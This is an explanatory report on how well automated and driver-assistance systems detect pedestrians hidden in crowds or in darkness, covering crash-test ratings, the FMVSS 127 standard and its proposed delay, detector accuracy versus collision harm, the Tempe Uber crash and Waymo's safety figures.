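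According to *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023), the European consumer programme Euro NCAP has a child mannequin step out at 5 km/h from behind a large parked vehicle, and the US insurers' institute runs a very similar test. In 2023, the EU's rules for approving automated vehicles did not include such a scenario. Replacing the parked vehicle with a group of mannequins would come closer to testing for a pedestrian hidden by a crowd. This test would be hard to stage for an automated car because the car may slow down for the group, and the child's movement would then have to be timed to its actual speed.

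Simulation avoids this difficulty. Gu and colleagues extended SMIRK's single-pedestrian scenes into 104 patterns with up to three people crossing from each side. Each group crosses the road in a line, so from the car its members mostly appear side by side and do not hide one another. A researcher could add a child behind a waiting group, then run the scene once with the detector's output and once with the correct positions of everyone in view. Planner-centric measures make the same comparison, but the researcher would count collisions instead of changed decisions. Collisions that occur only with the detector's output would be the harm due to its misses.

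## Low light

Unlike a person hidden in a crowd, someone in dark clothes beside an unlit road usually leaves a trace in the camera image, but it may be too weak for a detector to separate from the background. Its strength depends on the headlights, the clothing, the camera and the lights of other cars.

### What darkness does to a camera image

A camera pixel counts the photons that reach it during the exposure. The count varies randomly, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of its mean, and this variation is called photon noise. Suppose a pixel showing a dark coat collects 100 photons on average and a pixel showing the road behind it collects 200. The difference of 100 is about seven times the noise on the brighter pixel, which is √200, or about 14.

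The light from a headlight falls off with the square of the distance. At twice the distance, the two pixels collect 25 and 50 photons, and the coat stands out by only 3.5 times the noise. The person also covers a quarter as many pixels, so the detector has fewer pixels to average over. The camera's electronics add more noise, which matters most when photon counts are low.

Glare reduces contrast. When an oncoming car's headlamps shine into the camera, some of their light scatters in the windscreen and lens and spreads across the image. If this adds 800 photons to each pixel, pixels showing the coat collect 900 and those showing the road collect 1,000. The coat goes from half as bright as the road to 90% as bright, and the difference between them is about three times the noise. Pixels close to the headlamps reach their maximum value and record no detail.

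A longer exposure collects more photons, but it blurs anything that moves. A person crossing at 5 km/h moves about 4 centimetres in 30 milliseconds, or two pixels if a metre at that distance spans 50 pixels. A car turning at 10 degrees per second shifts the whole image by about five pixels in the same time.

Carmakers can also put more light on the road, within limits. NHTSA explains that headlights have to balance long-distance visibility against glare for other drivers, which is why cars have both low and high beams. Most drivers use their high beams too little, according to a 2022 headlight rule reproduced by J. J. Keller. The rule describes two partial remedies: high-beam assist, which switches between the beams automatically, and adaptive beams, which change their pattern to light more of the road without dazzling anyone. For now, pedestrian detectors routinely have to work with low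 beams on unlit roads.

How much this matters depends on speed. A car that starts braking after 0.5 seconds and slows at 7 m/s² needs 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h, 46 metres from 80 km/h and 69 metres from 100 km/h. If its low beams make a dark coat detectable at 50 metres (again an invented figure), it stops easily from 60 km/h and barely from 80 km/h. From 100 km/h it hits the person at about 59 km/h, even if the detector makes no mistakes within those 50 metres.

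### Lidar, radar and thermal cameras

Lidar and radar supply their own illumination. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which gives a person's distance and rough shape as well at night as by day, though fog and snow scatter the pulses. Radar does the same with radio waves and also measures how fast an object is approaching. Fog affects radar much less than lidar, but radar locates objects less precisely, and a person reflects far less of the signal than a car does.

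A thermal camera needs no illumination because it records the heat that bodies radiate. A pedestrian stands out clearly on a cold night and less clearly on a warm one, when the road may be nearly as warm as the person. Ordinary glass blocks this radiation, so a carmaker cannot mount the camera behind a standard windscreen.

Much of the case for extra sensors comes from the companies that sell them. Mobility Engineering's *Designing and Assessing Vehicle Safety Functions with a Use Case Approach*, by two employees of the lidar maker Velodyne, argues that adding lidar would make pedestrian braking work at night as well as by day, and cites the company's own test video as evidence. FLIR's *FMVSS No. 127 Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Test Report* recommends the thermal cameras that FLIR makes, because they work in darkness, headlight glare and most fog. Physics supports both companies'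 claims about darkness, but neither document is independent evidence of how many collisions the sensors would prevent.

*Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), provides some independent evidence on radar. It describes track tests of eight small SUVs in full darkness. The Volkswagen Taos, which had only radar, did essentially as well in the dark as in daylight, but its daylight performance was the worst of the eight. The two best performers in the dark, a Toyota C-HR and a Ford Bronco Sport, combined radar with a camera. Three other cars with the same combination did no better than two that had only cameras.

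Whether a second sensor helps therefore depends on how the software uses it. SMIRK brakes only if both the radar and the camera detect the pedestrian, so the radar cannot compensate when the camera fails to detect someone in the dark. A system that brakes on radar alone would avoid this problem but would also brake for more objects that are not people.

### Learned detectors by day and by night

The detector that Taylor and colleagues tested missed more objects at night than on clear days, and the one that Herd and colleagues tested missed more people on rainy nights, but neither comparison isolates the effect of darkness. People on the street at night are in different places and at different distances from the car, and a detector may have been trained on few night images. The measured miss rate at night is also probably too low because, as with people hidden in a crowd, annotators cannot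 label someone who is invisible in the image. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026) works around this by using a thermal camera alongside the ordinary one to help label people in low-light images.

Developers have three main ways to reduce misses at night, and each addresses a different cause.

Night training data help when a detector fails because it has not learned what people look like in headlights. *NightOwls* (2018) provides 279,000 frames recorded at night in three countries. It reports that several detectors performed poorly at night, and clearly worse than in daytime, even after training on night images. These detectors are now old, but the result suggests that unfamiliarity explains only part of the loss, and more night images cannot recover details of a pedestrian that the camera barely recorded.

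Image enhancement brightens the picture before it reaches the detector. In the example of the coat, multiplying every count by five gives 500 and 1,000, but it also multiplies the noise by five, so the coat stands out no more than before. Brightening can still help a detector trained on daytime images, because the picture then looks more like its training images. Retraining the detector on night images could achieve much the same, so a fair test of an enhancement method has to compare it with a detector trained on the original night images. Removing noise adds a risk, because a network that fills in plausible detail can smooth away a faint pedestrian.

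Of the three, only added sensors bring in new information. The usual test is KAIST, a Korean data set of matching colour and thermal images. On its standard subset, which leaves out small and heavily hidden people, *Improving Multispectral Pedestrian Detection by Addressing Modality Imbalance Problems* (2020) reports a log-average miss rate of about 8% both by day and at night. With a thermal camera, darkness made almost no difference on this benchmark. This is the strongest of the three results, but it comes from one set of recordings and gives no evidence about hot nights in other climates.

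### Children and people with darker skin

A detector may miss some groups of people more often than others, and low light could widen the gap. Published findings are consistent for children but not for skin colour.

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, had annotators sort pedestrians in BDD100K into two groups by skin type, using a scale from dermatology. The detectors they tested performed worse on the group with darker skin. Neither time of day nor occlusion explained the difference, which suggests night images were not its main cause.

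Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images, with 20,115 labels for age and 3,513 for skin tone. The first version of their paper, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), reported that detection differed by 19.67% between adults and children and by 7.52% between people with lighter and darker skin. The skin-tone difference grew when brightness and contrast were low. The revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), puts the gap for children at 20.14% and no longer gives skin tone as a main finding. Its main finding about night is that detection differed significantly between women and men.

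The finding on children is the most convincing, because the gap in detection between children and adults is large and has an obvious cause. A child 1.1 metres tall looks as small in the image as a 1.7-metre adult about one and a half times as far away. This does not make the gap less dangerous, since the car needs the same distance to stop for a child as for an adult. The overall figure does not show whether darkness widens the gap.

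The evidence on skin tone is harder to interpret. Annotators can label skin only where they can see it, so the people who are hardest to see at night are missing from the comparison. Clothing covers most of the body, and from 40 metres away a dark coat should affect the image more than a dark face. If one group in the sample wore darker clothes, the effect of their clothing would look like an effect of skin tone. A controlled test would keep the clothing, distance and lighting the same and change only the skin tone, which is feasible with mannequins or in simulation.

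### How IIHS tests cars at night

Whole-vehicle tests cover the headlights, tracker and brakes as well as the detector. The cars in the IIHS tests have driver-assistance systems, which a driver is supposed to supervise, so a failure means the system gave no help. The results do not show how an automated vehicle with more sensors would perform.

IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) describes the institute's first night rating. An adult mannequin either crosses the road, with the car at 19 or 40 km/h, or walks along the edge of the lane, with the car at 40 or 60 km/h. Surrounding light is below 1 lux. Testers run each trial five times on a dry surface, test high and low beams separately, and score the average reduction in speed. Cars with high-beam assist get an adjusted score because their high beams are more likely to be on. The daytime test also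 has a child run out from behind parked cars, but IIHS left this out of the night test because few child pedestrians die at night.

Of the first 23 cars rated at night, four earned superior, seven advanced, eight basic and four no credit. In daylight, 19 of the 23 had earned superior or advanced. Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the mannequin in every scenario, at every speed and on both high and low beams. None of the cars rated advanced avoided it at 60 km/h, and most performed poorly on low beams even at lower speeds. Three Volkswagens that use only radar kept their daytime scores, so their night ratings do not come from night tests.

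In the earlier track tests of eight SUVs, IIHS found no clear link between headlight ratings and results in the dark. The two cars that did worst on low beams had good headlights, while the C-HR did best on low beams even when fitted with poor headlights. The sample is small, but it suggests that the differences in results came mostly from the cars' sensors and software, and that better headlights are not an easy remedy.

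Five runs also provide little evidence of reliability. If a car avoids the mannequin in all five, the calculation for tests without failures rules out only failure rates above 45%, with 95% confidence. A superior rating is therefore good evidence that a car can detect someone in the dark, but not that it nearly always does.

### Reflective clothing

The study by Kidd and Spivey, in which the Honda CR-V failed on an unlit road, also tested whether clothing can make pedestrians easier to detect. Autobody News' *Pedestrian Safety Gear Fails to Aid Automated Crash Prevention* lists the mannequin's four outfits: white clothing, black clothing, black clothing with reflective strips, and black trousers with a highly reflective jacket. The testers drove at 40 km/h with no road lighting, with 10 lux on the crossing, and with the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends.

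Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) reports that a Mazda CX-5 hit the mannequin in 88% of trials, about as often as the Honda. Neither car slowed when the mannequin wore reflective strips on its limbs. Road workers wear such strips because human drivers recognise the pattern of moving arms and legs. A detector trained on whole bodies may fail to recognise a person from a few bright bars on a black background. This explanation is plausible, but the test cannot confirm it because the researchers had no access to the detectors' output.

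The Subaru Forester avoided the mannequin in all but one trial, so a car can detect people in such clothing. But a pedestrian who dresses to be safer may be less visible to the other two cars. A good night rating does not guarantee detection in these conditions. According to IIHS, the CR-V had earned the second-best night rating, advanced, before it hit the mannequin in most of these trials.

### Crashes on lit and unlit roads

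Crash records cover more situations than the few scenarios used in track tests. For IIHS, Jessica Cicchino used nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes to compare cars from model years 2017 to 2020 with and without pedestrian braking. She accounted for headlight quality and for drivers' age and gender. Cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer pedestrian crashes with injuries. She also had data on the lighting and speed limit for about 650 of the crashes.

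| Circumstances | Reduction in the odds of a pedestrian crash |
|---|---|
| Daylight | 32% |
| Dawn, dusk or night, with artificial lighting | 33% |
| Night, without lighting | None |
| Speed limit up to 25 mph (40 km/h) | 32% |
| Speed limit 30–35 mph (48–56 km/h) | 34% |
| Speed limit 50 mph (80 km/h) or more | None |

The lack of an effect on unlit roads matters because many pedestrians die there. In 2018, more US pedestrians died on unlit roads at night than in daylight, according to Mobility Engineering.

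Darkness may not be the only reason the systems made no difference on unlit roads. Unlit roads are often fast roads, and the systems made no difference on fast roads either, so each result may partly reflect the other. Only some of the 650 crashes were on unlit roads, which makes the estimate uncertain. The study also counts a crash when a car brakes from 60 to 30 km/h before it hits someone, although the person is much more likely to survive. It therefore does not show that the systems saved nobody on dark roads.

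The crash data and the clothing tests appear to conflict on lit roads, but their results can both be true. In the crash data, the systems were as effective under street lighting as in daylight, whereas in the clothing tests the CR-V and the CX-5 hit the mannequin so often that many of the collisions must have happened on a lit crossing. The crash study averages over many makes and over slower, easier encounters, and a reduction of a third still leaves two-thirds of the crashes. The track tests used one fairly difficult scenario and two cars that handled it badly.

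The cars in the crash study are now old, and IIHS noted that the better performers in its track tests were too new to be included. The study is therefore weak evidence about the cars on sale today, though it is good evidence that a system which worked by day could fail to prevent crashes in the dark.

### The darkness tests in FMVSS 127

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 will require automatic pedestrian braking on new light vehicles in the United States and includes tests in the dark. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR) sets stricter conditions than the 2022 IIHS rating.

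| | IIHS night rating | FMVSS 127 in the dark |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding light | Below 1 lux | At most 0.2 lux |
| Adult crossing from the right | 19 and 40 km/h | Any speed from 10 to 60 km/h |
| Adult walking along the road | 40 and 60 km/h | Any speed from 10 to 65 km/h |
| Adult standing in the lane | Not tested | Any speed from 10 to 55 km/h |
| Headlights | Low and high beams, weighted | Low and high beams, each must pass |
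| Result needed | Points for reducing speed | No contact |

Because the tester may choose any speed in the range, a manufacturer cannot tune the car to two known speeds. In the crossing test at 60 km/h, the mannequin starts 4 metres to the side of the car's path and walks at 5 km/h. It sets off about 2.9 seconds before the impact, when the car is 48 metres away. With the delay and braking assumed above, the car needs 28 metres to stop, so it has 20 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to recognise that a barely lit figure is walking into its path.

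Passing the test shows that the car can detect and avoid an adult mannequin in the dark when other conditions are very favourable. The track is dry and empty, the sensors are clean, and testers do not drive in rain or fog or towards a low moon. The procedure includes no oncoming headlights. The tests with a child who steps out from behind parked cars and with a runner from the left take place only in daylight. A car could therefore comply and still fail to detect children in the dark or anyone beside an oncoming car.

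The tests for needless braking also take place only in daylight. The car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars at 80 km/h, and must not brake noticeably harder than the driver does. A manufacturer could therefore pass the darkness tests by lowering the detector's confidence threshold at night, and no test would reveal the additional false alarms. Taylor and colleagues found that a lower threshold at night produced dozens of false alarms per image, so the risk is real, although a carmaker would have other reasons not to sell such a car.

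The standard requires the car to alert the driver if it adjusts its performance so far that it would no longer meet the requirements. The wording is less clear on whether this covers a system that gets worse after sunset without adjusting anything.

### Euro NCAP

Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme, awards points instead of setting a legal minimum. Its night tests have included an adult crossing under street lights, with the car on low beams, and an adult walking along an unlit road, with the car on high beams. A careful driver would use the same beams in those settings. The tests omit low beams on an unlit road. In that condition, the CR-V did not slow down for a mannequin in black, and FMVSS 127 requires a car to stop.

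The points can also depend on factors unrelated to detection. In an older version of the protocol, Euro NCAP gave a car no points for pedestrian and cyclist braking if it scored below 22 in the tests of how badly its front end injures people. This sensibly encouraged safer front ends, since braking will not prevent every impact. But a car that scored low under this rule may still brake well, so a buyer who wants to know how it performs in the dark has to look for the result of the individual test.

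### When the US standard takes effect

The compliance date for FMVSS 127 is still 1 September 2029, with one more year for small manufacturers. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving both dates back by two years, to 2031 and 2032. The notice of proposed rulemaking is open for comment for 60 days after its publication in the Federal Register, and the existing dates apply until NHTSA adopts a final rule. The headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* nevertheless suggests a completed decision, and Land Line's *NHTSA* reports it as one.

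Darkness is one of the two main reasons for the proposal. NHTSA says preliminary tests indicated that model year 2025 cars have trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light, but its announcement includes no figures. In 2024, a senior NHTSA official called the technology "mature enough to require" in all new cars. The agency now fears that manufacturers could be unable to certify some vehicles and therefore unable to sell them.

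Carmakers have opposed the standard from the start. The National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned NHTSA in June 2024 and won only small changes. The association went to court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews the standard. According to a Reuters report published by Boursorama, *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, the association considers compliance practically impossible with available technology. Its main example is the requirement to stop for a vehicle ahead from up to 100 km/h, which does not involve pedestrians at night.

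Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and says that 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. This is a weak reply to the point about low light, because many of the cars that failed in the dark also had such a system. The Pathfinder and the Forester are better evidence that carmakers could comply. But their good results came from tests with a crossing pedestrian and a car speed of no more than 40 km/h, and a car at 60 km/h has 2.25 times as much kinetic energy as it does at 40 km/h.

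NHTSA expects the standard to save at least 360 lives a year, including those saved in collisions between vehicles as well as with pedestrians. It has also asked for data on needless braking and on whether the requirements are practicable, so the darkness tests could still change before they apply to any car.

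## Does a more accurate detector leave less hazard?

When a supplier offers a carmaker a new detector with a higher accuracy score, it is tempting to conclude that the car will hit fewer people. That conclusion depends on five claims, and an ordinary benchmark tests only the first:

1. The detector's average accuracy rises.
2. Its accuracy also rises in the difficult condition, such as darkness.
3. Safety-relevant misses fall, not only misses in general.
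4. The vehicle acts on the additional detections in time.
5. The car does not meet the difficult condition more often than before.

A more accurate detector can still leave less hazard if one of the argument's claims is false. For example, a detector might improve so much in the dark that the car can drive there more often and still do less harm. But each false claim reduces the benefit, and the hazard can end up greater than before.

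### How a 25% gain becomes a 7% gain

Suppose a tenth of a car's encounters with pedestrians are hard, for instance because it is dark, and a miss in a hard encounter does on average five times as much harm as a miss in an easy one. These figures are invented.

expected harm per encounter = Σ (share of encounters × miss rate × harm per miss)

In this example, 90% of encounters are easy and 10% are hard, and a miss counts as one unit of harm in an easy encounter and five in a hard one. If the old detector misses 1% of pedestrians in easy encounters and 20% in hard ones, the expected harm per encounter is 0.9 × 0.01 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.109. A new detector cuts the miss rate in easy encounters to 0.2% but does no better in hard ones.

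| | Hard encounters | Misses, easy | Misses, hard | Average miss rate | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old detector | 10% | 1% | 20% | 2.90% | 0.109 |
| New detector | 10% | 0.2% | 20% | 2.18% | 0.102 |
| New detector, twice as many hard encounters | 20% | 0.2% | 20% | 4.16% | 0.202 |
| Same average gain, all of it in hard encounters | 10% | 1% | 12.8% | 2.18% | 0.073 |

The average miss rate falls by 25%, but expected harm falls by only 7%, because hard encounters caused 92% of the harm and their miss rate has not changed. If the carmaker responds to the better score by letting the car drive more in the dark, and the share of hard encounters doubles to 20%, expected harm per encounter rises to about 85% above its original value. An increase from 10% to 10.7% would be enough to cancel the reduction in harm. The benchmark score would not reflect any of this, because the benchmark's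 mix of images stays the same.

The detector in the last row has the same average miss rate as the new one, but all of its improvement is in hard encounters, and it cuts expected harm by 33%. A carmaker that knows only the average miss rate cannot tell which of the two detectors it is buying.

### Accuracy on average and in the difficult condition

Average accuracy has clearly risen, though only slowly on crowd benchmarks since 2020, but it has not clearly risen in every difficult condition. The CityPersons results show a clear gain for heavily hidden pedestrians. The NightOwls results and the IIHS crash study are less encouraging about darkness, although the crash study covers whole vehicles, so its results may not be due to the detector.

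A detector can also get worse in the hard condition while its average improves. If the new detector in the example missed 25% of pedestrians in hard encounters instead of 20%, the average miss rate would still be 8% lower than the old detector's, but expected harm would be 16% higher. Developers have some incentive to make this trade, and may not notice they are making it, because most test images show easy cases, and a small gain on those can outweigh a larger loss on hard ones. A carmaker can rule this out only by asking for both detectors' scores in each condition.

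### Detectors in simulated driving

The most direct way to check whether better scores mean fewer collisions is to drive the same car with different detectors. Simulation makes this practical. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested 16 lidar detectors in the CARLA simulator in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained eight types of network and saved each one after 36 and 72 hours of training, so that the detectors would differ in quality. Each detector then drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres through dense traffic in six simulated towns.

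Only the detector varied. The tracker passed an object to the planner, a neural network called PlanT, only after following it for four consecutive frames. The simulator supplied the lane position and traffic light states, so mistakes about those could not affect the comparison. Schreier and colleagues counted collisions and calculated how closely the count correlated with each accuracy score.

Liao and colleagues report a similar test from their earlier work, which compared detection scores with the collision rate in simulated driving. The table gives the correlations from both studies without their signs, so they range from 0 (no linear relationship between score and collision rate) to 1 (a perfect linear relationship).

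| Score | Schreier and colleagues | Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.903 | 0.699 |
| Average precision, nearer objects weighted more | 0.955 | – |
| nuScenes detection score | 0.907 | 0.806 |
| nuScenes score combined with Liao and colleagues' box score | – | 0.925 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 | – |
| Change in the end point of the planned path | 0.653 | – |

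These high correlations are good evidence that accuracy matters. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in collisions that a score accounts for. For average precision, this is 82% in the first study but only 49% in the second. In both studies, the score that took distance into account predicted collisions better than plain average precision, which supports the idea that some misses matter more than others. Liao and colleagues tested their own measure, so someone else needs to confirm their result.

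The low values for the planned path are surprising, because planner-centric measures should be closer to the outcome than a count of boxes. The values may be low because Schreier and colleagues averaged the change over every frame of a route, so a large error just before a collision would barely affect the average among thousands of small, harmless ones. A measure that singled out the worst moments might do better.

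The first study probably makes average precision look more useful than it would be to a carmaker. Half of the detectors were only half trained, and predicting that a poor detector will lead to more collisions than a good one is easier than ranking two good ones. The researchers also computed the scores from the same drives in which they counted the collisions, whereas a carmaker has scores from a benchmark recorded elsewhere. The correlation of 0.903 is also uncertain because the study tested only 16 detectors. Its 95% range would run from 0.74 to 0.97 if the detectors were independent, but they were not quite independent because each network appears twice.

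Schreier and colleagues warn that another planner could react to other features of the detections. They give no separate result for pedestrians, and their detectors used lidar, which works as well at night as by day. The study therefore supports a link between average accuracy and average collisions, but does not test whether a camera-based detector with higher average accuracy is safer on a dark road.

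The link may also weaken as systems improve. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight complete driving models on NAVSIM, which scores planned paths on recorded scenes, and Bench2Drive, in which the model drives in a simulator. The overall NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive driving score, but its collision component alone reached only 0.45. The paper attributes this to ceiling effects. When nearly every model gets almost full marks, their ranking means little. The same could happen to pedestrian detectors on clear daytime images.

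Training for the errors that matter can help more directly. Liao and colleagues changed the overlap score so that the near side of an object counts for more:

weight of a point = (distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α

With α = 1 and a truck whose centre is 10 metres away, a point at 8 metres has a weight of 1.25 and one at 12 metres has a weight of 0.83. This score was built into the training of SparseDrive, a single network that detects objects and plans a path, to make it place objects more safely rather than find more of them. SparseDrive's collision rate fell by nearly 30%.

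### When an extra detection changes nothing

Even a correct detection of a critical pedestrian prevents a collision only if the car responds to it. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, describe a simple braking controller that makes this precise. Each detected object creates a demand for braking, and the car follows the largest one:

action = the strongest level whose threshold the largest demand reaches

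The car's response levels include keeping speed, decelerating and braking hard. If the car is already decelerating for a truck, detecting a pedestrian changes its response only if the pedestrian requires hard braking. If it is already braking hard, further detections cannot change its response.

Pham and colleagues use this to save computing power. Their system first examines the whole image at low resolution, then uses the planner to find where an unseen object would change the action. It runs the detector at high resolution only on those areas and on the objects that led to the current decision. On three sets of driving recordings, the system used only 22–27% of the pixels and chose the same action as it would have with the whole frame at high resolution in 97.5–98.7% of frames, so most of the extra detail made no difference to braking.

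Accuracy still matters, but this is an argument for putting it where the planner needs it. The comparison has a safety limitation because it measures the car's behavior against what the car would have done with the high-resolution detector, not against what would have been safe. If that detector also misses a pedestrian in the dark, the car drives on in both cases and the comparison shows perfect agreement.

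### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber automated test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the collision from the vehicle's data. The road was dry and had street lighting. The car, a modified Volvo with lidar, radar and cameras, was travelling at about 71 km/h.

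| Seconds before impact | What the system registered | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, by radar | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, by lidar | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
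| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | Registered an emergency and held back braking |
| 0.2 | Still a bicycle in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |

The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 110 metres away when the radar first detected the woman. With a 0.5-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², it could have stopped in about 38 metres. The system therefore had more than three seconds to determine that she was crossing.

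It failed to do so because of how it predicted movement. Whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions and could not calculate a direction of travel. It therefore treated her as stationary or predicted that she would follow the lane, as a vehicle or cyclist normally would, even though she was walking steadily across the road the whole time.

The system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but another design decision then prevented it from braking. Uber's engineers were worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, so they had programmed the car to wait for one second in any emergency while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over. It did not warn the operator when that second began. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it slowed down gently,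 even though braking hard might have saved the pedestrian by reducing the impact speed.

The car was roughly 22 metres from the woman 1.2 seconds before impact. Braking at 7 m/s² from that point would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 28 km/h, ignoring the time the brakes need to build up force. She would have had a far better chance of surviving.

Volvo's emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated how it would have responded, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Volvo's system detected her at 50 metres, less than half the distance at which Uber's radar had registered her, and started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which is optimistic at night. Still, the result suggests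 that a system that detects a person later but brakes promptly can do better than one that detects her early but delays braking.

The detector may still have been partly at fault, however. A benchmark for pedestrian detection would count a pedestrian labelled as a vehicle as a miss. According to the NTSB, the system could sometimes predict that a person would cross the road outside a crosswalk, but only while it continuously classified them as a pedestrian, which it never did here. A detector that had recognised her as a pedestrian from the start might therefore have saved her. A tracker that kept her earlier positions might also have saved her, even with the same detections. Uber made that change to the tracker after the crash, and also allowed the car to brake fully when braking could reduce the severity of a crash but not prevent it.

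Volk and colleagues cite the crash as a reason for their safety metric and suggest that more complete tests of environmental conditions could have avoided accidents like it. This seems doubtful, because although darkness affected the forward camera, whose recording shows the woman only about two seconds before impact, the radar and lidar had detected her much earlier. Their other suggestion, to score the consistency of a system's classifications over time, is much more relevant to this crash.

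The NTSB identified the probable cause as the operator looking at her phone instead of the road, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to react. The lesson about detection still holds, because Uber relied on her to do the emergency braking that its system suppressed, so neither braked until it was too late.

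### When a better detector drives in harder places

Developers usually improve a detector so that the car can drive in more places and at more times. The claim that exposure does not grow is therefore the one they are most likely to invalidate deliberately.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, shows how quickly exposure can change. In June, Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million driverless miles up to the end of March, and included Atlanta in its analysis for the first time. Three months later the total was 271 million, an increase of almost a quarter. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the taxis now operate in 15 cities. The number of hard encounters has almost certainly grown as well. It is harder to say whether their share has grown, because that depends on when and where customers want to travel.

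A car's exposure can increase without increasing harm on the road. A driverless taxi that takes a passenger home at midnight may replace a car with a tired human driver, in which case the taxi should be compared with that driver, not with its own daytime record. The 85% increase in the worked example makes it harder for the carmaker to show in its safety case that the vehicle meets its acceptance criterion, even if pedestrians are safer overall.

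This defence is weaker for driver assistance, where a person is supposed to catch the system's misses. The operator in Tempe had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. On the evening of the crash, she looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB calls such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. A better detector would have given her even more uneventful trips. It is plausible that some supervisors would then pay even less attention and that the remaining misses would do more harm, though one crash is not enough to estimate the size of this effect.

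### The case for accuracy

Accuracy still matters, because a planner cannot brake for someone whom no sensor has detected. Liao and colleagues point out that the planner could protect such people only by driving so cautiously everywhere that the car would become much less useful. Nearly everything the car does later requires detection, but not any particular accuracy score.

Gains in the hard condition also matter a great deal. If the new detector in the worked example had halved the miss rate in hard encounters to 10%, expected harm would still have fallen by 7% even if the number of hard encounters had doubled. Even gains that affect only easy encounters are worth having, as long as nobody uses them to justify driving in worse conditions.

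Fewer false alarms can also reduce hazard. Uber held back braking because it did not trust its own detections. A developer with a more reliable detector can let the car brake at once, or lower the confidence threshold to find more people without causing constant needless stops. The improvement could therefore reduce both missed pedestrians and false alarms, provided that the developer changes the later stages to use it.

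### What driverless fleets have achieved

The most impressive evidence comes from real streets, where Waymo compares its taxis with human drivers in the same five urban areas. The latest figures cover 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres) up to June 2026. Waymo's taxis had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, about 93% fewer than the 93 that the average human driver would have had over the same distance. The gap is too large for chance to explain. If the human figure is exact, the 95% range for the reduction is about 84% to 97%.

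The human figure is an estimate, though, because many injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo raises the police figures by assuming that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the expected number would be about 63, and seven would still be 89% fewer.

Pedestrian crashes also fell by more than most other types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of crash types, notes that a type whose rate falls by more than the total also makes up a smaller share of all crashes. By Waymo's figures, pedestrian crashes make up about 9% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers and about 4% of Waymo's own. Rear-end crashes fell by only 48%, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

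An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the general picture. It covers 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers', and 81% lower for crashes with injuries. By city, its rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because no other company discloses how far its cars drive without a human driver.

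Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. In their view, the result mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. But braking can hardly explain the whole reduction in pedestrian crashes. In the IIHS study of ordinary cars, those with automatic braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, far short of Waymo's 93%, although newer systems may do better. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in the same article that such totals can serve as publicity that plays down rare and difficult cases.

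### What fleet totals cannot show

Koopman's point matters most for a single condition such as darkness. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot adjust the human benchmark for the time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. It also cites research showing that crash rates are generally higher late at night. The comparison therefore understates Waymo's relative safety if its taxis do a larger share of their driving at night than other cars do, and overstates it if they do a smaller share. The comparison does not cover snow, because the cities get hardly any.

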